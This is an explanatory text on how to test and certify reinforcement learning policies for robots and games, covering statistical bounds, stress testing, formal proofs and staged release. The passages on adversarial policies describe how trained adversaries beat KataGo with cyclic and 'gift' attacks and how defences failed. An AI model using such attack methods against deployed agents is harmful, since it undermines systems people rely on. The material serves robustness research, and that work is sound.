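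The same paper describes an agent with no internal memory that appears to remember which way to turn. A tile at the start of a wide corridor shows the correct direction to take at the end. This agent and one with an internal memory both choose correctly at least 97% of the time. When the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite wall halfway along, the one with memory still succeeded 99.6% of the time, but the one without fell to 10.7% for one kind of tile and 0.4% for the other. It had walked along the wall on the correct side and then turned towards whichever wall was nearer. A delivery robot that worked this way would pass every test in an empty lobby but go to the wrong desk after a visitor bumped into it.

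### Testing every instance of a class

The DeepMind researchers also tested whether agents could complete every task in a class. Their example is a square room with a reward that can lie anywhere. Agent A trained with the reward in all parts of the room, and agent B trained with it only in the southern quarter. The two are nearly indistinguishable when the reward is in the south.

The researchers divided the room into quarters, moved the reward at random and estimated the success rate in each.

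| Reward in the | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| West | 0.988 | 0.711 |
| East | 0.987 | 0.507 |
| North | 0.985 | 0.230 |

If all quarters are equally likely, B's average is 0.61. The separate rates are more useful because they show where B fails and that its performance gets worse with distance from the south.

Each rate is still an average over a quarter of the room. B's 0.711 in the west could mean that it succeeds seven times in ten everywhere there, or that it always succeeds near the southern edge and never near the northern one. The researchers suggest dividing the room more finely. This takes more trials, and it works only if the divisions match how failures cluster. Dividing the delivery robot's range by load alone would put its 125 bad configurations in a group of 9,375 with a 15 kg load, and that group's success rate would still be 98.7%.

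### Searching for the worst configuration

If testers don't suspect where the agent will fail, an algorithm can use the results so far to choose the next test. A simple version starts in any configuration and runs trials in all its neighbours, which differ from it by one step up or down in one factor. It moves to the neighbour with the lowest success rate and repeats. The delivery robot has seven factors, so each configuration has at most 14 neighbours.

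This search works well if the robot gets gradually less steady as loads rise and friction falls, because each step then leads closer to the failure. If the robot is perfectly steady until all four conditions coincide, results from neighbouring configurations don't help locate the failure, and the search is little better than random testing. Measuring something finer than success, such as how far the robot tilted, can make those results useful again.

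A search for the lowest success rate can also get stuck on impossible configurations, so Samvelyan's method, MADRID, searches for high regret instead. He applied it to TiZero, an agent trained to play a simulated football game:

1. Divide the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball, and keep an archive with one situation for each cell and each of several reference policies.
2. Pick a stored situation and alter it slightly.
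3. Let TiZero and the reference policy both play from there. The gap between their results is the estimated regret.
4. Store the new situation if its regret is higher than that of the one already in its place.

The archive maps weaknesses across the pitch, including one that involves the offside rule, whereas a plain search for the worst case would return a single point. But the method can't find a weakness that all the reference policies share.

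### The most likely way to fail

For a robot among people, some failure is nearly always possible. If eight visitors walk straight at it from all sides, it can't avoid them. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore searches for the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) states the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, s_t, a_t), subject to s_t ∈ E.

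Here E is the set of failures, such as collisions, and the actions a belong to the surroundings. They set how each pedestrian moves and how large each sensor error is. The search is itself a reinforcement learning problem:

1. The searcher chooses the next events in the surroundings.
2. The simulator carries them out, lets the robot's policy respond, and returns the probability of those events and whether a failure occurred.
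3. The searcher receives a reward that is higher for likelier events, plus a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.
4. Over many runs, it learns to cause failures with events that are as ordinary as possible.

Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward turns the product of many probabilities into a sum. Suppose the delivery robot hits someone in two scenarios. In the first, the person stops suddenly in front of it, which has a probability of 0.001. In the second, the robot makes three small sensor errors in a row, each with a probability of 0.2, giving a joint probability of 0.008. The searcher's total reward is −6.9 for the sudden stop and −4.8 for the errors, so it selects the errors, and engineers can fix the more likely problem first. However, 0.008 is the probability of only this one route to a collision, and the overall collision rate could be much higher.

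The simulator can be a black box, so the method works for a policy of any size. Lee used it to look for near-collisions in a prototype of an aircraft collision avoidance system. He also describes a version that looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another. This version would suit developers who keep updating a policy, because it can find failures that the latest update introduced.

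Results depend heavily on the search method. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search did, with less computation. But rewarding likely events can lead the search method to pick only those events and never reach a failure, as Koren and Kochenderfer note in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (2020). Engineers usually add a hint, such as a bonus for bringing the pedestrian closer to the car. Koren and Kochenderfer instead used Go-Explore, a method designed for hard-to-reach rewards, and found failures without such hints in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods couldn't solve.

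### Opponents that beat a superhuman Go program

The best-known failures of this kind are in the board game Go, in which players surround each other's stones to capture them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the network's output for any position but couldn't read its weights, and it learned only from its own moves.

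The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs. Its main strategy, the *cyclic attack*, is to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group. KataGo misjudges how safe the ring is, and the adversary surrounds and captures it. Human experts learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

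*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) tested three defences. KataGo's developers had already tried the first, which was to start some of its practice games, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions with such rings. The second was nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and a new adversary then trained against KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's type of network with a *vision transformer*, in case the old type caused the vulnerability.

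The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won. "Visits" is the number of positions the program examines before each move, and 64 is enough for superhuman play.

| Program under attack | Attack | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
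| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Independent adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new cyclic attack won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. But no defended program withstood a new adversary, and attacks often took little computation. The gift attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, took 6% of the computation used to train its victim, and the independent adversary took less than 5%.

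All the programs had learned to beat the attacks they trained against. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to earlier adversaries, but small changes in the shape of the ring could still fool it. Human players find the variants similar and about equally easy to stop. As with the robot arms trained on moved cameras, success against known changes was a poor predictor of success against unfamiliar ones.

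Similar results have appeared outside Go. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained adversaries that were not the victim's direct opponents, in tasks including the game StarCraft II. Retraining the victim did not protect it once the attackers retrained too and their number changed. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks and defences for a simulated car and humanoid over eight rounds. Some attacks still succeeded against the updated defences, and in later rounds attackers began to target the defences themselves. The humanoid results exclude attacks that did no harm when run without any defence, since their failure would otherwise have counted as a successful defence.

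### Where KataGo stands in 2026

KataGo is still improving. Its training site announced new, very strong networks in March and April 2026, and its *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) adds experimental support for training transformers. But the vision transformer's 78% loss rate suggests that changing the network alone won't remove the weakness.

The published ratings can't show whether the weakness remains. They are based on about two million games, but all were between KataGo networks, which don't play like the adversaries. A newly trained adversary would be a much better test, but none seems to have been published for the 2026 networks.

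In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, with a two-stone head start and a limit of 20 seconds for each of KataGo's moves (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026). In the deciding game he avoided fights and protected his territory, a strategy unlike a cyclic attack. The match shows that KataGo's lead over the best human is smaller than many people thought, but it doesn't show whether cyclic attacks still work.

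### Whether failures caused by an adversary count

Someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games could reasonably ignore this weakness, because the dangerous rings are so rare in those games that they barely affect its average performance. But a single reliable attack refutes any claim that KataGo is robust in the worst case against every legal opponent.

A claim about ordinary use therefore needs to state the assumption that nobody is trying to make the agent fail. This assumption is safer for some agents than for others. Once the cyclic attack was public, anyone could learn it, so its past rarity no longer indicated how often KataGo would face it. Visitors who discover that the delivery robot always gives way are adversaries in the same sense, even if they only want to reach the lift sooner.

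Some attacks are so precise that chance would almost never produce them. Suppose an attack on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, needs an error with the right sign in each of its eleven readings for five steps. Random errors would have the right signs about once in 2⁵⁵ (36 quadrillion) attempts. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, however, a constant error in one reading ruined Hopper's policy, and a badly calibrated sensor could cause such an error without an adversary.

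Testers can find out which kind they have by keeping an attack's main feature, such as the ring, and randomising everything else. If the agent still often fails, ordinary use could plausibly trigger the failure too, so it belongs in the evidence even for a claim that excludes adversaries.

### Proving that a small controller never hits the wall

A proof covers every possible sequence of events, including those that no search would try. *Reachability analysis* works out all the states a system can reach and checks that none of them is forbidden.

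Take a robot in a corridor whose walls are 0.5 metres to either side of the centre line. Let x be its distance to the right of the line, in metres. The proof needs a model of the robot's movement, a model of its sensor, and the policy:

- With each stride, the robot moves sideways by its chosen correction u and a slip w of at most 0.1 metres: x′ = x + u + w.
- The sensor reports y = x + e, with an error e of at most 0.05.
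- The policy corrects half of the reported distance: u = −0.5y.

The claim is that a robot that starts within 0.4 metres of the line never gets further away than that. The proof goes as follows:

1. *Bound each quantity.* If x lies between −0.4 and 0.4, then y lies between −0.45 and 0.45, and u between −0.225 and 0.225.
2. *Add the bounds.* The next x is at most 0.4 + 0.225 + 0.1 = 0.725, which is beyond the wall. This bound is correct but useless, because it includes a robot that is far to the right and still steps to the right.
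3. *Split the starting interval* into eight pieces, each 0.1 metres wide, and repeat. If x lies between 0.3 and 0.4, then u lies between −0.225 and −0.125, so the next x lies between −0.025 and 0.375.
4. *Check all the pieces.* None of them can lead to a distance above 0.375.
5. *Repeat the argument.* After one stride, the robot is still within 0.4 metres, so the same bounds apply to the next stride and to every later one.

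For this policy, simple algebra gives a tighter bound of 0.325. Simple algebra rarely works for a neural network, but software can bound the output of each layer in turn and split the pieces further where the bounds are too loose.

A *barrier certificate* proves the same thing with a function B(x) that is at most zero at every starting point and above zero at the walls. If no stride can take the robot from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is above zero, the robot never reaches a wall. Here B(x) = x² − 0.16 works. It is zero at a distance of 0.4, and one stride from anywhere within 0.4 leads to a distance of at most 0.325, where B is about −0.05. This method doesn't require following the robot over time, but it does require finding a suitable function and checking the condition in every state.

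### How large a system a proof can cover

The corridor example has one state variable. If each variable needs eight pieces and checking a piece takes a millisecond, the cost grows quickly:

| State variables | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4, as for a pole on a cart | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 8 | 17 million | 5 hours |
| 11, as for Hopper | 8.6 billion | 99 days |
| 20 | about 10¹⁸ | 37 million years |

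Better software avoids much of the splitting by tracking the link between x and u, so these figures are not a hard limit. Linear systems are also far easier to verify than legs that hit the ground. As a rough guide, a complete proof is realistic for a learned policy with a handful of state variables, but not for a walking robot with a camera.

Traditional robust control also guarantees stability for every disturbance within a limit, but *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes it as largely restricted to linear systems whose dynamics don't change. It extends to some nonlinear systems if the nonlinear part has a known bound. The survey assumes that the robot can measure its state directly, though perhaps with noise. A camera doesn't fit this assumption, because the proof would need a model of every image the camera could capture in a corridor, including those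 taken through a fogged lens.

Every such guarantee depends on the assumptions the engineers wrote into the problem. If worn feet let the robot slip by 0.25 metres, a robot that starts at 0.4 can be at 0.475 after one stride and past the wall after two. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to robots that slip less.

Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that the policy is only encouraged to respect. Real slips have no strict upper limit, so the corridor proof usually supports only a probabilistic claim. If one stride in 10,000 slips by more than 0.1 metres, the guarantee doesn't cover about 0.5% of 50-stride trips, which is half the failure rate that the delivery robot's 99% criterion allows. The proof also covers only staying off the walls, so a robot that never leaves the door would satisfy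 it without delivering the box.

### Certificates from added noise

*Randomised smoothing* works for networks of any size because it needs only trials. The designers add random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every reading before the policy receives it. Let p be the success rate of this noisy policy. If something then alters the readings by a total of at most δ, the success rate is still at least

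Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With p = 0.99, the guaranteed rate is 97% if δ is half of σ, 91% if δ equals σ, and 63% if δ is twice σ. More noise therefore covers larger errors, but it usually also lowers p.

The total δ is the square root of the sum of squared errors across all readings and steps, so the certificate is weak against lasting faults. A constant error c in one reading gives a δ of about 7c over 50 steps. If σ and δ are both 0.1, the certificate covers a constant error of only 0.014, although the policy copes with random noise of 0.1 in every reading throughout the trial.

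Chen and colleagues note that the certificate applies only to the smoothed policy, so the robot must keep adding the noise in use. The certificate also assumes the same surroundings as in the trials that measured p, so it doesn't cover, for example, a floor with less friction.

| Method | What it shows | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | The system never enters a forbidden state | Equations of motion, largest disturbance, sensor model |
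| Barrier certificate | The same | The same |
| Randomised smoothing | The noisy policy succeeds with at least a stated probability | The surroundings in the trials, a limit on the total error in the readings, enough trials to estimate p |

### A failed search compared with a proof

A failure found by a search can refute a claim of robustness once testers have reproduced the failure on the real robot and ruled out a simulator error. If the search finds no failures, there may still be some that a different method or more computation would find.

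In Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, weak adversaries made the program look more robust than it was. At 4,096 visits, the independent adversary won only 4% of its games against the final program and stopped improving. Researchers who had run only that search might have concluded that the program was nearly safe when given more visits. But the final adversary of the nine rounds won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. It also beat three earlier versions of the program that had looked fairly robust against their own adversaries, so the earlier searches for adversaries had probably got stuck.

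Testers can measure how good a search is by planting a fault. They could alter the delivery robot's policy so that the robot falls whenever the four conditions from the start of this section coincide, then run the search ten times. If the search finds the planted fault only twice, its failure to find a real fault is weak evidence that none exists. If it finds the planted fault every time, that failure is good evidence against real faults of a similar size and kind, though not against a fault that is much better hidden.

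A proof supports a stronger claim than a search does, but about a narrower subject. For the corridor, it would show that this policy cannot touch the wall if slips are at most 0.1 metres and sensor errors are at most 0.05. A search could not establish this, and once it is proved, there is no need to search further inside the model. Searching outside the model, for example with larger slips, is still worthwhile because it shows which of the proof's assumptions would be most dangerous to get wrong. The robot can then monitor that quantity in use and stop if it exceeds the assumed limit, such as a slip of more than 0.1 metres, because the proof no longer applies.

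## How far tests support a claim about the real world

A walking robot with a camera is too complex for a complete proof, and a search that finds no failures may have missed the conditions that cause them. Evidence for the delivery robot's 99% success rate therefore has to come mainly from counting successes and failures in ordinary trials.

### What a clean run of trials shows

Suppose the robot completes n deliveries in one configuration without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials don't influence each other, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, testers rule out every p that would make this probability less than 5%. The highest failure rate they can't rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so it is

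p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is about 3/n when n is large.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 95% confidence level describes the test method. A robot that fails in 5% or more of trials has at most a 5% chance of completing 59 trials without a failure.

Testing more configurations makes it more likely that some will pass by luck. If 100 configurations each have a true failure rate of 5%, about five of them will pass a 59-trial test by chance. To publish a list of passing configurations with 95% confidence that none is there by luck, testers can divide the 5% chance of error among all 100. Each configuration then needs 149 clean trials to rule out a 5% failure rate at 99.95% confidence.

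The delivery robot's claim needs no such correction because it is made for all six configurations together or not at all. If the failure rate in any configuration is above 1%, 299 trials there will include at least one failure at least 95% of the time, and a single failure is enough to prevent the claim. So 299 trials without a failure in each configuration are enough, or 1,794 in total. At three minutes per delivery, this takes about 90 hours.

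But a test that allows no failures also rejects good robots. One that fails once in 1,000 deliveries, ten times less often than the claim allows, has only a 17% chance of completing all 1,794. The *Clopper-Pearson bound* handles tests with failures. For k failures in n trials, it is the p that solves

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The left side is the probability of k failures or fewer. With k = 0, the equation reduces to the earlier one.

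| Failures allowed | Trials needed to rule out a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

If the test allows up to three failures in 773 deliveries per configuration, the good robot passes in all six 95% of the time, but the test takes 4,638 deliveries in total.

Before they start, testers have to choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. Suppose they accept a robot that completes 299 trials without failing, but if it fails once, they extend the test to 473 trials and accept it if it doesn't fail again. A robot with a 1% failure rate then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

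### CORE-RL as a worked procedure

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, turn these bounds into an acceptance test for a buyer who can send observations to a policy and receive actions, but can't see how it works or how the seller trained it. The procedure, published in October 2026, runs as follows:

1. The buyer defines the goal, a safety cost and a budget for that cost. A trial fails if the agent misses the goal, exceeds the budget or does both.
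2. The policy runs 10,000 simulated trials without noise.
3. The buyer adds noise to the observations and the actions. Each can have noise of 0, 5 or 10% of its full range, which gives nine combinations including the one without noise. Each gets 10,000 trials.
4. The buyer calculates the Clopper-Pearson bound for each combination, with a correction that keeps confidence across all nine at 90%.
5. A combination passes if its bound is at most 5%. The combinations that pass form the policy's certified operational design domain.

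The buyer uses a single failure measure for safety and task completion because a bad agent could score perfectly on either one alone. An agent that ends every trial immediately never breaks a safety limit, and one that ignores the limits may always reach its goal.

GS and colleagues tested four policies on each of three simulated bodies: a four-legged "ant", a car and a point-like robot. They trained the policies using the standard algorithms PPO and TRPO, each with and without a penalty for unsafe behaviour. The table shows six of the twelve results without noise, in percent.

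| Body | Training | Misses goal | Breaks safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | Fail |
| Ant | TRPO with penalty | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Pass |
| Car | PPO | 0.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.4 | Fail |
| Car | PPO with penalty | 10.1 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 14.5 | Fail |
| Car | TRPO with penalty | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | Fail |
| Point | TRPO with penalty | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | Pass |

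Only two policies passed. Each policy comes from a single training run, so the results are only weak evidence of which algorithm is better.

Adding 10% random noise to the actions of the point robot's passing policy left its failure rate at 3.0%, but adding 5% noise to its observations raised the rate to 38.9%. A buyer would learn from these tests that the policy tolerates imprecise motors but needs accurate sensors.

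Results near the 5% limit are harder to use. Without noise, the car's best policy failed at a measured rate of 4.6%, which means only that the trials didn't establish a true rate below 5%. The true rate may well be below it. The policy passed with 5% and 10% noise in its actions, at 4.4% and 4.35%, but the noise probably didn't help, since differences this small are within chance.

The verdict also depends heavily on the safety budget. The training penalty was set for a budget of 25, while the test allowed 100. In a second set of tests with small, bounded disturbances, the point robot's average upper bound rose from 3.3% to 47.5% when the budget was lowered from 100 to 25.

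The bounded disturbances that GS and colleagues describe as adversarial did surprisingly little harm. The point robot's failure rate was 2.9% with disturbances of up to 6% in the observations, but rose to 25.2% with ordinary uniform noise at the 5% setting. A capable adversary should do at least as much damage as random noise of a similar size. Either the two scales differ or the attack was weak, so these certificates are poor evidence of safety against an adversary.

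The procedure also gives a lower bound on average reward, but this bound was sometimes too low to be useful. The point robot averaged 21.7 points, and its bound was −278. The formula uses the reward's full possible range, which the published numbers imply is about 20,000 points.

Finally, the paper suggests saving trials by starting with a small test and continuing only if the results look promising. It lists 45 trials without a failure, or 77 with one, as enough to rule out a 5% failure rate at 90% confidence. But a buyer who plans 45 trials and extends the test to 77 after one failure would accept a policy with a 5% failure rate 14.5% of the time instead of 10%.

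### What independence requires

All these bounds assume that trials are independent and come from the same distribution. GS and colleagues meet this assumption by resetting the simulator before each trial, drawing a new starting state and new noise, and carrying nothing over from earlier trials.

Real-world trials run close together share the same floor, battery and weather, so one condition can affect many of them. Suppose the cleaners use a slippery polish on one day in ten, and the robot falls in every trial on those days and in none on other days. Its overall failure rate is 10%, but testers who run 59 trials in a single day have a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If they run one trial on each of 59 randomly chosen days, that chance is only 0.2%. The calculation with 59 trials is valid only in the second case, because the first test samples just one day.

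### Few trials and few objects

Robotics papers seldom report nearly this many trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 methods for controlling robot hands, 54 of which use reinforcement learning in simulation. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments, 19 don't state how many trials they ran. Among the 39 that give a number for each task or condition, the most common number is ten and the median is 15. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

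Measuring a success rate to within ten percentage points takes about 100 trials. With 20 trials per policy, testers can't reliably distinguish two policies whose success rates differ by 20 points. Using the same starting conditions for both policies helps, and Abuelsamen calculates that 57 matched pairs of trials would usually be enough to detect that difference.

For a claim about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects tested matters more than the number of trials. A robot hand might always hold 80% of objects and never the other 20%. If testers choose ten objects at random and try each 100 times, there is an 11% chance that the hand can hold all ten, which would produce 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials. If the testers treated these trials as independent, they would put the failure rate below 0.3%, when it is 20%.

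Abuelsamen proposes testing on 93 objects to estimate a success rate to within ten percentage points. Of the 40 papers that state how many unfamiliar objects they used, half used ten or fewer. The number of buildings matters in the same way, because a thousand deliveries in two lobbies still sample only two lobbies.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

There is a valid way to check results after every trial. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use it to decide whether a new policy is better than an old one. Their method keeps an evidence score X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it updates the score as follows:

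X ← X × (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets before those results are available. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Testers can therefore stop and declare the new policy better as soon as X reaches 20. With ξ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in which only the new policy succeeds are enough, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

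Giving partial credit reduces the number of trials needed, because a score of 90% provides more information than "failure". On five real manipulation tasks with a planned total of 500 trials, the method needed 286 trials with graded scores, while the best sequential method for plain success or failure needed 376. The paper also compares reinforcement learning algorithms on seven simulated tasks, where the method needed 894 trials instead of 14,000 to distinguish PPO from DDPG. Most of the differences on those tasks were large, and smaller differences take many more trials to detect.

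A similar score can test whether one robot's failure rate is below a fixed limit. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, testers can multiply the score by 0.999/0.99 after each success and by 0.1 after each failure. The score reaches 20 after 332 trials without a failure, compared with 299 for a test of fixed length, and each failure means the test needs about 254 more successes. The test needs the extra 33 trials because it lets testers stop at any time.

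### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap, but their success rate may be wrong. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, estimate the error by running some configurations both in simulation and on the real robot:

estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

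If the simulated average is 90%, and the real robot scores ten points lower than the simulator over the pairs, the estimate is 80%.

One experiment tested the method on a robot arm, using 60 pairs of real and simulated trials and up to 700 further simulated objects. Real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision. In a second experiment, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%. In a third, the correlation was close to zero and the method did not reduce the number of real trials needed. The policies learned from demonstrations, but the calculation doesn't depend on how a policy was trained.

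Real trials are still necessary when a simulator omits a cause of failure, because no number of simulated trials will reveal it. If that cause ruins one delivery in 50, there is a 30% chance that it won't show up in 60 real trials.

Simulation can also support a weaker claim, that one policy performs better than another. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) reports that results on its 120 simulated tasks correlate with those of a real-world benchmark. This supports using simulation to rank policies, but a simulated success rate can still be far from the real one. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 trials in simulation and 47 of 50 on the real robot.

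### Conditions outside the range

Even perfect knowledge of the failure rate inside the range leaves a gap. Let p be the failure rate inside it and q the share of real use that falls outside. In the worst case, the robot always fails outside the range, and its overall failure rate is

q + (1 − q)p.

If p is 0.1% and q is 2%, the overall rate is 2.1%. Ten times as many trials might lower p to 0.01%, but the overall rate would still be 2.01%. To keep it below 1%, the designers have to bring q below about 0.9%, either by widening the range or by not using the robot in conditions outside it.

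If the range is fixed, estimating q is simple in principle. Staff check a random sample of real deliveries and count how many fall outside the range. If 299 in a row are inside, q is below 1% at 95% confidence. Combined with the 0.1% bound on the failure rate inside the range, this puts the overall failure rate below about 1.1%. Confidence in this total is only 90%, because either bound could be wrong.

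This works only for conditions that staff can recognise as outside the range. A different method estimates how often something entirely new will happen. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

probability that the next condition is new ≈ N₁/n,

where n is the number of deliveries so far and N₁ is the number of conditions that have occurred exactly once. If staff log 1,000 deliveries and 20 conditions appear only once, about 2% of future deliveries should involve a condition missing from the log.

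N₁/n is the share of logged deliveries whose condition occurred in no other logged delivery. Each logged delivery is compared with about 1,000 others, and the next delivery will be too, so this share estimates the chance that its condition will be new.

The estimate depends on how staff sort conditions. It is 100% if they record the exact position of every visitor, because every delivery is then unique, but it soon falls to zero if they record only "busy" or "quiet". It leaves out conditions that nobody records, such as a delayed camera image.

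The estimate also assumes that the future will resemble the log, but a log from July contains no information about ice in January. Conditions that last for a while also distort the estimate. A builders' ramp that stays for a week appears in the log dozens of times, so it isn't counted as a rare event, even though scaffolding put up next month would be just as new to the robot. The estimate also doesn't show how many new conditions will make the robot fail.

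### Assumptions that make generalisation provable

Kirk and colleagues argue that designers almost certainly can't prove that success in the tested configurations carries over to the rest if they know only that the problem consists of separate configurations. Their definition of a contextual MDP allows the next configuration to contradict all the others. For example, a robot may have learned in 200 buildings that a green arrow points to the front desk, but in the 201st the arrow may point to the fire exit. They don't give a formal proof, but examples like this are easy to construct.

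Guaranteeing real-world performance from test results requires further assumptions, most commonly that the training and test configurations come from the same distribution. For example, suppose a company picks 59 buildings at random from all those where its robot will work, and the robot passes a fixed test in each. The company can then be 95% confident that the robot would fail that test in fewer than 5% of all the buildings where it will work. This guarantee no longer holds if the company starts selling to hospitals, because the sample wasn't drawn from a group that included them. Similarly, tests in simulated buildings can't provide this guarantee for real ones, because the sample contains no real buildings.

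Other assumptions concern the structure of the environment, such as a *block MDP*, in which each observation comes from one of a smaller number of hidden states. Two lobbies with different wallpaper could then have the same hidden states, and an agent that learns to ignore wallpaper can treat them alike. Kirk and colleagues cite work in which the limits on how much exploration an agent needs depend on the number of hidden states rather than the much larger number of possible images.

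In a *factored Markov decision process* (factored MDP), each part of the world directly affects only a few others. If lighting never affects how a heavy box shifts, the agent can learn about the two separately. But the policy it learns may still not handle them independently. In Fei and colleagues' tests of robot arms, all 15 pairs of changes did more harm together than expected from their separate effects.

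Engineers often also assume smoothness, expecting a bridge that holds ten tonnes to hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that software testers can't rely on this assumption, because software fails under specific, non-obvious combinations of events and not just under heavy stress. For a learned policy on a physical robot, the assumption seems to hold only partly. Carrying a slightly heavier box usually makes walking slightly harder, but KataGo could lose a whole group of stones after a small change in the shape of a ring.

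### Rare failures and fatal crashes

When a failure is very serious, the acceptable rate may be too low to measure. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the formula for clean trials to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing at 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

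This is the best case, with no deaths. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles in police and other records, so about four million miles without one would be enough.

Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion about software much earlier. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the requirement that some aircraft systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

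Fixing each fault as it appears improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to show up first. In one control system, testers had spent 6,380 units of running time by the 40th failure, and the expected time to the next was 289 units. By the 130th failure, they had spent 74,364 units, and the expected time had risen to 1,054. Nearly twelve times as much testing had made the system less than four times as reliable. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

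IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate the very highest levels of reliability, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Self-driving cars have covered far more distance since these calculations. Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had reached about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported roughly 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

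This is strong evidence about injuries but not about deaths. Over 127 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as the average human driver would cause 1.4 deaths on average and have a 25% chance of causing none. The figures also apply only to the cities, roads and weather in which the cars operate.

Waymo's driving record provides little evidence about reinforcement learning in particular. In 2022, its researchers described a driving policy trained by imitating people and by reinforcement learning at the same time. But driving companies publish few details about how much of the system on the road is trained this way. The cars also depend on perception networks, maps and separate safety checks, so their mileage is evidence about the whole system.

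### Staged release

Kalra and Paddock conclude that regulators need rules that can change as evidence accumulates. One way to do this is *staged release*, which starts with a few robots in one building and expands to more robots and buildings, with each step depending on the results so far.

After n deliveries without a failure, the formula for clean trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n, so the expected number of failures in a next stage of m deliveries is at most about 3m/n. Whatever n is, a stage as large as all previous use combined risks up to about three expected failures, and one ten times as large risks up to about 30. Doubling total use at each stage is reasonable if a failure means a dropped box. If a failure means a death, three may be far too many, and evidence from another source is needed before the next stage begins.

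Unlike laboratory trials, staged release also samples real use, including conditions that nobody listed. It works only if staff notice failures and can stop the robots quickly. The early stages also have to resemble the later ones. Companies have good reasons to start in easy places, but a thousand deliveries in a quiet, dry office don't justify doubling the number of robots in a busy hospital. Each new kind of building needs its own small first stage.

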